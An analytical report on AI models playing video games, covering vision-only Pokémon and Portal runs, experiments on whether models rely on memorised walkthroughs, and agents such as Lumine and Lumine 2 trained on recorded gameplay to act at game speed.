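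A company also chooses which runs to put on a launch page. This is less of a problem for Claude Plays Pokémon, because anyone could watch the months in which the model made no progress. The *FireRed* result has some outside support. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's vision-only win took place on a public stream. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent attempt to repeat Fable 5's run.

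Jev, the small model built for fast decisions, played *Pokémon Red* in September 2026 with far more help than Fable 5 had. Its harness read the game's memory, found routes and supplied a guide. This largely gave Jev what Fable 5 had to work out from the picture: where it was, how to get to the next place and why it should go there. The two runs therefore test very different things, even though the games have nearly the same story.

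Anthropic's second gaming result concerns memory. It comes from *Slay the Spire*, in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through randomly arranged encounters. Anthropic gave its models files for keeping notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic does not report the underlying rates or the number of games. The rate of reaching the final act could have risen from 2% to 6% or from 30% to 90%, and only the second would mean that the model plays the game well.

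The random encounters make a memorised route useless, which is an advantage over Pokémon. OpenAI points to an even better case, in which Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. This was only one win, and the sequel resembles its predecessor, but no guide to the new game could have been in the training data.

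### GPT-6 Astra finishes Portal

*Portal* is a more demanding test of perception than Pokémon. The player moves through three-dimensional rooms and shoots linked openings onto walls and floors, so whatever enters one comes out of the other. Many puzzles also require timing, for example to fall into one opening and fly out of the other at speed. In September 2026, an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the game to the end.

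CozyBlaze explains the set-up in 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026), a Chinese news report. A modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can freeze the game, kept *Portal* paused while Astra was thinking. When Astra sent inputs, the tool resumed the game and carried them out. Astra received screenshots and the character's position. tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* adds that the set-up used Astra's updated system for retaining information over a long series of decisions.

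The run took 3,336 tool calls and almost 24 hours, of which about two hours were actual play. On average, each call took 26 seconds, including about two seconds of play that followed it. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's prices for developers, or about 17 cents per call, but CozyBlaze's subscription of $200 a month covered it.

Astra could take as long as it liked to plan a jump before the harness carried out the inputs, so the run doesn't show that it could play *Portal* at normal speed. Because it had position data, it also didn't have to work out where the player was, which is one of the harder perception problems in a three-dimensional game. The remaining task was still considerable, because Astra had to find usable surfaces in the picture, work out how the openings would connect and keep going through every room. It may have known many of the solutions, since players have published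 walkthroughs of *Portal* since the game came out in 2007. CozyBlaze sees the run as a step towards OpenAI's 2016 goal of a single agent that can solve many different games, and doesn't regard it as a standardised benchmark.

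## Tests of whether models rely on memorised game guides

Walkthroughs of *Portal* and the older Pokémon games have been online for years, so a model that finishes one of these games may be following directions it memorised in training. A harness that supplies only screenshots keeps maps out of the prompt, but the model may already have memorised them. In July 2026 Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who writes such harnesses, began a series of experiments that show how much a model can have memorised about a game before playing it, though how much this helps the model play is harder to measure.

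### FireRed with one screenshot per turn

Hu wanted to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5 could finish *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone. Anthropic had not published its harness, so Hu wrote one of about 800 lines. On each turn the model receives one screenshot and its own notes, and it can press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns the model summarises the conversation and the harness deletes the rest. The prompt tells the model to trust only the screen and its notes, not what it remembers about Pokémon.

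*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a single run of 2,000 turns on a Chinese fan translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first badge by turn 1,785 and was on the road to the next town when the run ended. The run had cost $65.40 by the first badge and $73.50 by the end. Hu estimates that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns, so the run supports the first part of Anthropic's claim but does not test the rest.

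The game may have stood still between turns, although Hu describes it as running while the model generates its next action. According to the prompt, the game advances only when the model acts, and the in-game timer moved by only about 19 minutes in almost seven hours. Such pauses matter little in Pokémon.

Hu noticed in the logs that Fable 5 had written down events before they happened. Early in *FireRed*, a shop clerk gives the player an item named Oak's Parcel to deliver to Professor Oak. Fable 5's notes at turn 78 already contained a plan to collect the parcel at the shop and take it to Oak, but the clerk didn't hand it over until turn 219. Nothing on the screen had mentioned the parcel by turn 78, so the name must have come from training.

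Hu's other examples are weaker. The game shows place names in Chinese, and the model's notes use English ones such as "Viridian" hundreds of times, but a model could do that by knowing only the translated names, without a walkthrough. The model also recognised a trainer on a later road by his famous remark about shorts, but that remark may have been on the screen at the time.

The instruction to ignore remembered knowledge didn't work. Fable 5 followed it only in that it waited for the screen to confirm its predictions before moving on. Hu argues that no wording could do better, because a player with no prior knowledge couldn't even recognise a dialogue box or a health bar. Researchers therefore can't use a prompt to control for knowledge of game guides.

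### Knowing the plot and knowing the map

Naming an item in advance shows that the model knows something about the game, but not that the knowledge made it play faster. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the same game, harness and number of turns as Fable 5. K3 also predicted that the shop clerk would hand over Oak's Parcel, but it won no badge and ended the run in a forest that Fable 5 had reached by about turn 700.

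Hu's explanation is that K3 remembers the outline of the story, while Fable 5 also remembers the map. For instance, K3 didn't know whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. But K3 may simply be worse at reading the screen or keeping track of events. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu traces about 470 of K3's turns to a single lost note. K3 recorded that it had delivered the parcel, dropped that line when it rewrote its notes, and walked back to repeat the errand. Even without those turns, K3 would have taken more than twice as long as Fable 5 to get as far.

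Fable 5 had not memorised everything about the *FireRed* map. On the first route it walked into a ledge, searched along it for a gap, and wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It had to find the path by trial and error, as a new player would. The clearest evidence of memory in the run is in its choices of what to do next and which town to visit, rather than in how it moved around the map.

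### Crystal and Sapphire

Fable 5's run on *Pokémon Crystal* complicates Hu's account. The model played a Chinese version with the same harness and never got across Route 29, the game's first road, in 763 turns that included three restarts. It identified ledges as one-way and recorded the gaps it had tried, but none led through. The run ended when Hu's credit ran out.

*Crystal* is an official game with plenty of guides. Hu attributes the failure to a weaker memory of the game's region, since the notes contained only broad objectives such as the next town. But the model never left the first road, so it had little chance to show more detailed knowledge, and Hu didn't test that knowledge separately. Hu also rules out vision as the cause because both games were in Chinese and played by the same model, but *Crystal*'s coarser graphics could make a gap in a ledge harder to see.

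In August, Hu tried a third official game. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that the model won its first badge at about turn 1,110, almost 700 turns sooner than in *FireRed*. By turn 2,000 it had reached the second gym leader and had a battle plan in its notes.

Fable 5 again wrote down much of the story in advance. At turn 539, before entering a wood, it predicted that it would meet a researcher and fight a member of a criminal gang there. Yet its notes called the game *Ruby* throughout. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* are sister games that share this story but have different gangs, and the model wrote "Team Aqua/Magma", which covers both. It was evidently recalling the shared story, and it never used the screen to find out which game it was playing.

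Hu had changed the harness in the meantime, so the faster badge is not a measure of better memory. The new prompt let the model decide what to record in its notes and dropped the advice to keep button sequences short. The model's average sequence grew from 3.3 presses to 4.3. Hu attributes the improvement mainly to these two changes.

### A hack without a guide

Hu then looked for a game that the model couldn't have read about, and chose *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a ROM hack released in Spanish in January 2026. The player joins the gang that is the enemy in the official games. *The Brave Wanderer* compares 2,000 turns of this hack with the *FireRed* run. The table also includes the *Sapphire* run where Hu gives figures for it. Hu estimated the hours of equivalent human play.

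| | *FireRed* | *Sapphire* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest point | First badge and the next road | First badge and the second gym | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play | 2.5 to 3 hours | – | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | About 690,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | – | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | – | 34 |
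| Repeated frames | 8% | – | 11% |

The model still played sensibly in many ways. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. The share of repeated frames barely rose, so the model wasn't just stuck in a loop.

Hu also says that the model completed about 10% of the main story in *FireRed* and 1% in the hack. This tenfold gap is misleading because the hack is much longer. *FireRed* takes about 25 hours, while Hu puts the hack at 60 to 80 hours or more. Estimated human playing time gives a fairer comparison. The model's progress would take a person about two and a half hours in *FireRed* and 40 to 60 minutes in the hack, so it got roughly three times as far in *FireRed*.

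The count of "blocked" needs a similar correction. The harness can't detect collisions, so Hu counted how often the model wrote the word. The raw count was 3.4 times as high in the hack as in *FireRed*, but the model also wrote 80% more in the hack, so it used the word about 1.9 times as often per output token.

### What else differed

Hu treats the gap as a rough estimate of how much memorised walkthroughs help, but acknowledges that this wasn't a clean experiment. Each game had only one run, and Hu warns that a second *FireRed* run might be much faster or slower. The games also start differently, *FireRed* in a quiet village and the hack in a warehouse maze that *FireRed* players reach only late in the game. Someone who knew neither game would probably also progress more slowly in the maze.

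That warehouse also undermines the description of the run as "zero knowledge". Hu notes that the hack reuses the location from *FireRed*, and the model correctly recalled that the original warehouse has doors with passwords. Although the hack's story was new to the model, the guides that had helped it before also covered some of the geography.

The harness may have differed too. Hu describes the rules as unchanged, but the hack was run after *Sapphire*, when the new notes rule was already in place. If the hack run used the newer harness, *Sapphire* is the better comparison for cost. The hack cost 21% more than *Sapphire*, compared with 54% more than *FireRed*, and needed about a third more output than *Sapphire*, compared with 80% more than *FireRed*. Progress would need the opposite correction, because the newer harness seems to help and the model might have fallen even further behind in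 the hack with the older one.

Some of the trouble in the hack had little to do with guides. At turn 456, Fable 5 noted that a building looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and walked past it. At turn 1,570 it was given a task at the Pokémon Center and couldn't find it. Hu concludes that the model is weak at turning pixels into a map, not at remembering. But the model had identified the building correctly the first time, and the harness had since deleted the conversation about 55 times. If the notes didn't record the building's location, forgetting explains the failure at least as well.

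Hu's runs show that Fable 5 knows the plots of famous Pokémon games in detail and uses that knowledge to plan. It progressed slowly in the hack, as one would expect if the knowledge helps a great deal. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the *Crystal* run shows that a model can do worse in a well-documented game than in an undocumented one.

Hu also proposes a cleaner test, in which the model plays the official *FireRed* with its map secretly rearranged. The graphics, rules and story would stay the same, but remembered directions would lead the model the wrong way. Hu announced this as the next experiment in the series, and none of the published runs uses a rearranged map.

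A test that rearranges a game's map would be most informative if the researcher counted wrong turns as well as progress. A model that keeps walking north to reach a town that has been moved to the east is relying on memory, while one that is lost for other reasons should make mistakes in all directions. Using several rearrangements would also make it less likely that the result was due to one map happening to be harder.

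### GameBoyWorlds

*GameBoyWorlds*, from September 2026, improves on Hu's comparison by first checking what models know. It asked frontier models how to advance in four Pokémon games, two official and two fan-made. GPT-5, for example, knew two facts about *Pokémon Red* that a human player has to discover by exploring. Thirsty guards block the way into one city, and a vending machine on a department store's roof sells a drink for them.

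The researchers then had one agent, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play all four games. Its harness helps with navigation, mapping and note-taking but doesn't read the games' memory or supply facts about them.

| Game | Steps the models knew | Did the agent get its first Pokémon? |
|---|---|---|
| *Red* (official) | Nearly all | Yes |
| *Crystal* (official) | Nearly all | Yes |
| *Brown* (fan-made) | Under 30% | No |
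| *Prism* (fan-made) | Under 30% | No |

On the first frame of *Red*, the agent set itself the goal of triggering a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave the town. Within 100 rounds of its planning loop, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, collected Oak's Parcel and carried it back to the laboratory. It got stuck there because it forgot it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In *Brown*, it visited houses in the first town and talked to people, but never walked south to the next town, where the player receives a Pokémon.

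This is better evidence than Hu's that guide knowledge matters, because the model and harness were the same and the quiz confirmed which games were familiar. Map design could still account for some of the gap. In *Red*, the scene with Oak starts as soon as the player tries to leave town, whereas in *Brown* the player must first walk to another town. Familiarity with the official games may even have misled the agent into looking for a professor close to home.

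If frontier models know nearly every step of *Crystal*'s story, as the quiz suggests, ignorance of the plot is unlikely to be why Hu's run got stuck on the game's first road. But the quiz asked about steps in the story, so it doesn't show whether models remember where the gaps in the ledges are.

The other half of *GameBoyWorlds* consists of 500 short tasks in ten official games from five series. Agents may practise on the first game of each series, but the second is for testing only. The test-only games include *Pokémon Crystal* and a *Zelda* title, which are famous enough to have guides of their own. Holding a game back from practice doesn't remove it from the model's original training data.

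Knowledge of game guides gives models only limited help in these short tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of them. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, completed only 38.8% of the tasks in *Pokémon Red*, one of the best-documented games in the set. Many failures came from misjudging positions on the screen or standing in the wrong place to interact with something, and a walkthrough helps little with either.

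The researchers also had Gemma write its own guides. A separate program explored the first game of each series and looked for unusual events, which Gemma used to write advice for the tasks in both games. Average success across the ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Performance improved in some games and fell in others, by 29% in the worst case. Guides written by experienced players are evidently much better than those a model can currently write from raw exploration.

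An older study, *FlashAdventure* (2025), also suggests that knowing about a game is separate from playing it well. It asked two models questions about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o mixed real game knowledge with invention in its answers to three of ten questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no prior knowledge but played better. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison. A quiz like this can detect guide knowledge, but it does not measure how much that knowledge contributes to a score.

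### New games and disguised ones

The most direct way to avoid existing guides is to make new games. *AI GameStore* uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write short browser versions of popular phone and computer games from their descriptions. A person plays each version and asks for corrections. This takes about half an hour per game. A person can play each of the first 100 games in two minutes, and the games pause every second so that the model being tested can choose its next actions.

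The researchers published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private. They tested seven models from 2025 and scored each as a percentage of the median human result. GPT-5.2 scored 6.7% on the ten public games and 8.3% on all 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.0% and 7.5%. These differences are well within the margins of error, and leaked solutions are very unlikely to have caused them because the games were new. The scores are more useful as a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public games than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation.

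A game remade as a new program may still be familiar. Human judges rated the similarity between the rules of each remake and those of the original at 86 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 for unrelated games. Good advice about the original should therefore often work in the remake. Even so, the models scored below a tenth of the human median, so such advice was evidently not enough.

OmniGameArena also uses new games, twelve in all. Before release, Lin and colleagues searched the web for each game's name, rules and scoring events and removed anything they found. Gemini still worked out the rules of half the games from screenshots, but any player who sees a gun and some monsters can guess the aim of a game. Designers can't make a new game free of this kind of general knowledge, and they have no reason to want to.

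Lin and colleagues also found that a model can learn a clean game too narrowly during the test. They had models write advice for themselves over ten rounds of play, while a second model rejected any advice that merely recorded the map's layout. In one game, floor tiles fall away one at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 advised itself to stand still on a safe tile, which tripled its survival time. This advice made it do worse in all three altered versions, including one where whole groups of tiles fell together. GPT-5.5 advised itself to move briefly and then look again. It improved less on the original game, but its advice helped in every altered version.

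Disguising a known game is less reliable than making a new one. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on tic-tac-toe under other descriptions, such as one that replaces X and O with B and W and never names the game. Many models recognised the game from the rules alone. Recognition fell sharply under heavier disguises, but the quality of play stayed much the same. The models could evidently work out good moves without identifying the game, but they may have relied on remembered strategies when they did identify it.

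Changing a game's rules has a larger effect than changing its graphics. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) cites work by Bateni and colleagues in which models did well on known games but failed on versions with changed rules. Giving a famous game new graphics is therefore a weak test of guide knowledge compared with changing what the player has to do.

Researchers can also vary the map while keeping the rules the same. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) does this on a modest scale, with up to five layouts for each of 118 small games. These layouts test whether a model can handle different maps, but they give little lasting protection against memorisation because they are fixed and public, and can end up in training data. A generator that creates new levels for every test, like the one behind CoinRun, protects better because no guide written before the test can describe the new levels.

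Even newly generated material can become predictable to a model. *EMemBench* (2026) creates memory questions from what an agent has just done in a game, so nobody could have published the answers beforehand. However, it warns that its method for writing the questions is fixed, so a model could learn the patterns in them. Similarly, training a model on thousands of levels from one generator prepares it for new levels from that generator, as the CoinRun agents showed.

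### How long a game stays unfamiliar

Showing the agent only the screen does not change what the model learned earlier. Answer leakage is a minor problem in most running games, but it would be even if the harness supplied coordinates. The model can still use everything it knows from game guides, as the Oak's Parcel example in Pokémon shows.

Training on the game itself can also contaminate the test, and outsiders can't easily distinguish its effects from guide knowledge. Hu wonders whether Anthropic, which has a long-running Pokémon project, trained Fable 5 specially on Pokémon, but has no evidence that it did. Hu suggests asking models from several companies the same obscure questions about *FireRed*. If they all answer equally well, special training by one company is a less likely explanation than the many guides online. This quiz would not detect practice that improved a model's play without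 teaching it any facts.

Practice on the official Pokémon games could well have helped Fable 5 in the hack. It handled menus, battles and catching Pokémon competently, and these work much as they do in the official games. Hu's further inference from the hack, that any special training doesn't carry over to an unseen game, therefore goes too far.

How long a new game stays uncontaminated depends on when somebody publishes a useful account of it and when the next model's training data ends. *Team Rocket Edition* had been public for only about half a year when Fable 5 played it. Hu assumed that the model knew nothing about the game, but didn't check with a quiz like the one in *GameBoyWorlds*. The hack will be less suitable for later models, partly because Hu archived the logs and all 2,087 frames, and posted a video that shows the model's reasoning beside the game.

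A public stream also reveals the map and the story to anyone who writes a guide, and a recording that includes the button presses can serve as training material. Keeping a game private delays this exposure, but testing a commercial model still means sending frames to the company that runs it, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its semi-private games.

Before each test, researchers can ask the new model what it knows about the game's story and map. A model that can't answer may still have practised on similar games, but it is unlikely to be following a walkthrough. If the model answers correctly, the researchers need another game. *AI GameStore* can replace each of its short games in half an hour. Replacing a game as long as *FireRed* takes far more work, so long games are the hardest to keep unfamiliar. They are also the games in which a walkthrough saves a player the most time.

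## Models trained on recorded gameplay to act at game speed

A gameplay recording that includes the player's inputs is more useful for training than a walkthrough because it pairs each frame with the keys the player pressed next. Since 2025, several teams have used such recordings to teach vision-language models, which read images and text and produce text, to play games directly. These models act several times a second while the game runs. They don't learn from scratch by reinforcement learning or depend on model-written controllers like the ones Zhao and colleagues used to raise Claude Opus 5.5's running-clock success rate on GameWorld from 41.2% to 67.6%.

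### From frames to key presses

ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025) describes the method step by step. Its agent, also named Lumine, plays *Genshin Impact*, an action game set in a large three-dimensional world. The researchers started from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

Lumine receives a frame every 200 milliseconds. For each one it writes a short line of text that controls the keyboard and mouse for the next 200 milliseconds. The line starts with three numbers, for how far to move the mouse horizontally and vertically and how far to turn its wheel. Six groups of keys follow, each covering 33 milliseconds. A line might look like this:

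`92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; F W; F W; F`

The mouse movement turns the camera to the right. Shift and W make the character dash forward for about a tenth of a second, then W keeps it moving for two more steps while the model presses F to try to open a treasure chest. The software holds a key down for as long as it appears in consecutive groups and releases it at the first group without it, so the model can produce both taps and long presses.

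During training, the model sees recorded frames and the algorithm adjusts it to give the player's actual inputs a higher probability. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise for each line is:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the recorded inputs)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the recorded inputs a probability of 50%, and 3.00 if it gave them 5%. The loss doesn't depend on winning, so the model learns to do what players did in similar situations, including their mistakes. The researchers kept recordings of players wandering aimlessly because these cover unusual situations that efficient play would miss.

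### Three stages of training

Contractors recorded 2,424 hours of play. Each started with a new account, completed the story of Mondstadt (the game's first region), and explored most of its map. This takes about 30 hours, so the recordings amount to roughly 80 playthroughs.

| Stage | Recorded play | What the recordings add |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,731 hours | Frames paired with key presses and mouse movements |
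| Instruction following | 200 hours | Written instructions, such as which object to collect |
| Reasoning | 15 hours | About 15,000 written thoughts |

For the first stage, the researchers removed most of the moments when players did nothing. They also mixed in ordinary images and text, about a fifth of the total, so that the model would keep its general knowledge. Lumine learned to pick up nearby objects within 100 hours of recorded play. It needed about 1,000 hours to learn combat and menus, and more to learn to find its way around.

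For the second stage, people labelled 165 hours of play by activity. A small model trained on these labels sorted the rest, and GPT-4.1 wrote matching instructions. For the third stage, annotators watched 27 recordings of the game's first story mission and wrote, in the first person, why the player changed course at each important moment.

The third stage taught Lumine to reason only when needed. At each frame, the first token it writes determines whether a thought comes before the action. In a 56-minute mission of about 16,800 frames, it wrote 593 thoughts, or about one every 28 frames.

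This saves time, and so does sending each group of keys to the game as soon as it is complete. When Lumine produces no thought, the first group is ready about 114 milliseconds after the frame. Each later group takes about 3 milliseconds to write, and at most 12, well under the 33 milliseconds available. When Lumine does produce a thought, the first group takes 234 milliseconds, so the character may stand still for a moment. GPT-6.1 Sol's median latency in AFK-Bench, 6.1 seconds, is more than 50 times Lumine's 114 milliseconds. To reach this speed, Lumine needed four data-centre graphics processors and a lot of engineering, which made it 25 times as fast as an unoptimised version.

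### A mission against the clock

The researchers gave Lumine three attempts at each of five parts of the first story mission, without pausing the game. They compared versions with and without written thoughts, and versions that saw only the latest frame with versions that saw up to 20.

| | Latest frame only | Up to 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Without thoughts | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| With thoughts | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

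Earlier frames helped partly because a delay of even 200 milliseconds is enough to make an action stale. A version that received only the latest frame would move the cursor, receive a frame from before the movement, and move the cursor again, overshooting the button. The versions with a history had a record of the movements they had already made.

Thoughts helped the model stick to its objective. Without them, it stopped for enemies and puzzles, then wandered because it had lost track of the mission. In a general-purpose model, this would be called a planning failure, and a written goal largely fixed it.

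The complete model finished the mission in 56 minutes. People new to the game averaged 78 minutes, and experienced players who had finished the same mission within the past week averaged 53. The experienced players are the fairer comparison, because Lumine was trained on dozens of recordings of this mission.

*Genshin Impact* also reduces the planning an agent has to do, because it displays the current objective and can show the way with a golden marker on the screen. In the one failed attempt, Lumine fell off a platform, didn't call up the marker, and roamed the city until time ran out. Following the marker is legitimate raw-screen play because the marker is part of the picture, but it spares the agent from working out where to go next, which *Pokémon Red* requires.

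On a separate set of 141 short tasks, nearly half of Lumine's errors came from misinterpreting the screen. It often overlooked a small object, turned to search elsewhere and lost sight of it. Control errors, such as pressing a key too late, were the least common.

Some of Lumine's failures disappeared when the instructions were more specific. It succeeded in 20% of attempts when told to collect an item floating in the air, and in every attempt when told to climb the stone pillar on the right first. This suggests that it could already control the climb but had not inferred that the climb was necessary.

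The researchers also gave the easiest tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other general-purpose models, pausing the game while they responded. Lumine did far better even before its second stage of training, and afterwards it succeeded more than 80% of the time in every category. The pause rules out latency as the reason for its lead. Training on the game is a likely cause, though the general-purpose models also used a different harness with prepared commands such as "turn" and "attack". Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

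### Lumine 2

In December 2026, a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released a successor that plays many games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent learned from over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a role-playing game set in a futuristic city, in 23.7 hours, and that of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. The researchers know of no earlier agent that had completed the main story of a modern big-budget game.

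Lumine 2 plays from raw pixels with a keyboard and mouse, and the game doesn't pause while it acts. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent builds on Qwen3.5-9B, a model only slightly larger than the first Lumine's, and reads five frames a second, as its predecessor did. Training used 256 data-centre graphics processors, but a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090, can run the agent and the game at the same time.

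Lumine 2 keeps a recent history of the last 24 seconds, compared with four seconds for the first Lumine. It also has an episodic history, which keeps the agent's earlier reasoning for several minutes. The first Lumine performed best with two seconds of frames and did worse with four. Its designers attributed this to the training clips, most of which were shorter than four seconds. Daniel Hussey suggested on a personal blog that too many frames might overload the model's attention. Lumine 2's longer history indicates that neither problem is fundamental.

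Several minutes is still very little in a game that lasts a day, and neither history still includes anything from an hour earlier. Lumine 2 can probably finish such games because the games record so much for the player. *Cyberpunk 2077* keeps a journal of missions, marks the next destination and saves progress, so a player who forgets the plot can still follow the marker, and one who dies can reload.

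Faisal compares the *Cyberpunk* time with an average of 27.3 hours for human players. Many people stop to explore or listen to the dialogue, so the comparison doesn't mean that Lumine 2 plays better than they do. The agent took 14.3 hours to complete the Mondstadt story from a new account, much longer than the roughly five hours that the first Lumine's designers give for its story missions. A new account has to reach certain ranks before the later missions open, which probably explains much of the difference.

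The completion times are also weak evidence of reliability. Faisal found no success rates or retry counts for individual games, so nobody outside the team can tell whether a typical attempt at *Cyberpunk 2077* reaches the end. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, a report for a Japanese games magazine, writes that performance varies from game to game and that the agent is sometimes rather clumsy.

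Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures suggest that agents are weak at remembering what they have seen and at in-context learning, which means learning something new during play without further training. An agent with poor in-context learning might lose to an unfamiliar enemy, reload and lose again in the same way. An observer would count that as a lack of persistence, even though the agent keeps trying.

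The evidence from the first Lumine fits this view, since control caused the fewest errors and a sentence of advice could turn failure into success. Hussey notes that it once wandered for hours before correcting a problem. But misreading the screen was the first Lumine's biggest weakness, and finishing the story doesn't show that Lumine 2 has overcome it. Google DeepMind (2026) has similar priorities, naming memory, learning over long periods and long-term planning as the abilities it wants to study in games, though this is a research agenda rather than a measurement.

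### How unseen is an unseen game?

Lumine 2 also finished the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was absent from its training recordings. The expansion has its own district, characters and missions, but shares the main game's controls, menus, weapons and style of mission. The result is therefore similar to the CoinRun agents' success on new levels from a familiar generator. Lumine 2 was not just following a memorised route, but the result doesn't show that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

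"Unseen" covers a wide range of tests, even across these two agents.

| Agent and test | Related play in the training recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lumine, *Genshin* first mission | The same mission, with written thoughts | Finished in 56 minutes |
| Lumine, later Mondstadt missions | The same missions, without written thoughts | Finished (about four hours for a person) |
| Lumine, first mission in a new *Genshin* region | Only Mondstadt | Finished (about one hour for a person) |
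| Lumine, *Wuthering Waves* | Only *Genshin* | Finished a 100-minute mission |
| Lumine, *Honkai: Star Rail* | Only *Genshin* | Finished the five-hour first chapter |
| Lumine 2, *Cyberpunk 2077* | The same game | Finished the main story |
| Lumine 2, *Phantom Liberty* | The main game, not the expansion | Finished the expansion's main story |
| Lumine 2, *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero* | Other games | Hours of progress in each |

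*Honkai: Star Rail* and *Genshin Impact* are both made by miHoYo and have similar menus and ways of guiding the player. Battles in *Honkai: Star Rail* are turn-based, so success there is better evidence of reading the screen and navigating than of quick reactions. *Wuthering Waves* is from another company but, like *Genshin Impact*, is an open-world action game, and it shares many of the same conventions. The first Lumine evidently learned skills that carry over to related games, unlike the Atari agents, whose skills did not carry over when researchers altered the layout of *Breakout*.

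*Phantom Blade Zero* is a better test of fast play because its battles happen in real time. It is also new enough that the underlying Qwen model is unlikely to have been trained on detailed guides to it. The model may have been trained on such guides to *Phantom Liberty*, which came out in 2023.

The results for Lumine 2 don't show how much worse it plays without practice, because finishing a story and making hours of progress are different measures. An agent could play for five hours and cover only what a person covers in one. A simple common measure would be:

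relative pace = human time to reach a point / agent's time to reach it

For *Cyberpunk 2077*, this gives 27.3 / 23.7, or about 1.15. The team evaluated Lumine 2 on 35 games, and Faisal counts 14 of them as unseen. Calculating the ratio for all 35 would allow a direct comparison between practised and new games. Success rates would have to be reported with it, since pace is measured only on runs that reach the chosen point.

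The first Lumine's short tasks allow a closer comparison because they use one measure throughout. In regions outside the recordings, the agent was about as good as before at finding and talking to characters, whose names appear above their heads, but worse at collecting unfamiliar objects and fighting unfamiliar enemies. The researchers left out puzzles because many depend on rules specific to a region. That is reasonable for testing practised skills in new places, but it removes the tasks that most require an agent to learn something new.

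### Other models trained on recorded play

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of public video covering over 1,000 games, far more games than Lumine 2 learned from. Public videos don't normally come with a record of the player's inputs, so the researchers chose ones that show the controller on screen and used software to read off the buttons. The model then learned to imitate these inputs.

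After both models had trained on a game new to NitroGen, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of a model trained from scratch. The increase is relative, so a rate of 40% would become about 61%, and it is the best case rather than the average. The figure measures how much earlier training helps a model learn a new game. The summary on the *NitroGen* project page doesn't mention the training on the new game, so a reader could easily take the figure as a measure of how well the model plays a game it has never practised.

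SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent from Google DeepMind, raises a similar problem. It first learns from human demonstrations, then improves in a new game through its own play, with feedback from Gemini (Google DeepMind, 2025). The developers can use recordings of that play to train the next version. SIMA 2 has also improved this way in new worlds created by Genie, a model that generates playable environments. Learning without human examples is valuable, but a game is no longer unseen once the agent has practised on it. A test of first-time play has to take place before that practice, and a test of learning should give the scores from before and after.

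The available figures for Game-TARS cover its amount of training, which is not evidence of how well the model plays games it wasn't trained on. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports that Game-TARS used about 20,000 hours of play in its first stage of training and 2,000 in its second, but cautions that comparing hours across projects is not a controlled test of how efficiently models learn. The same paper trains a smaller model on 150 hours of automatically produced play in *Minecraft* and *Roblox*, then tests it on benchmarks that include OmniGameArena. Testing on separate games is a good design because a model can't pass by remembering levels from its training set.

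In October 2026, researchers from miHoYo and several universities released GameScaling, eight models built on Qwen3.5 with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026) describes demonstrations in *Minecraft*, *Doom* and escape rooms but gives no scores on games excluded from training. The release would make it fairly easy to test whether the larger models transfer their skills better or just play the practised games better, since anyone can run models of different sizes on the same new game.

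### Speed is a matter of training

The *Quake* agents had already shown that a network can perceive and act quickly in a single game. Lumine 2 shows that one vision-language model can do so in many games, on a consumer graphics card. So when a general-purpose model fails because the game doesn't wait, the failure reflects how developers built and trained that model, not a limit on what vision-language models can do.

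Reply speed only partly explains how well a model plays. In the ROAR shooting game, Qwen 3.5 9B replied in about 97 milliseconds but scored 0.00 when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds. According to Faisal, Lumine 2 starts from this model. Training on recorded play is the obvious reason why Lumine 2 can finish *Cyberpunk 2077* while the original Qwen model could hardly collect coins, although the games and harnesses were also different.

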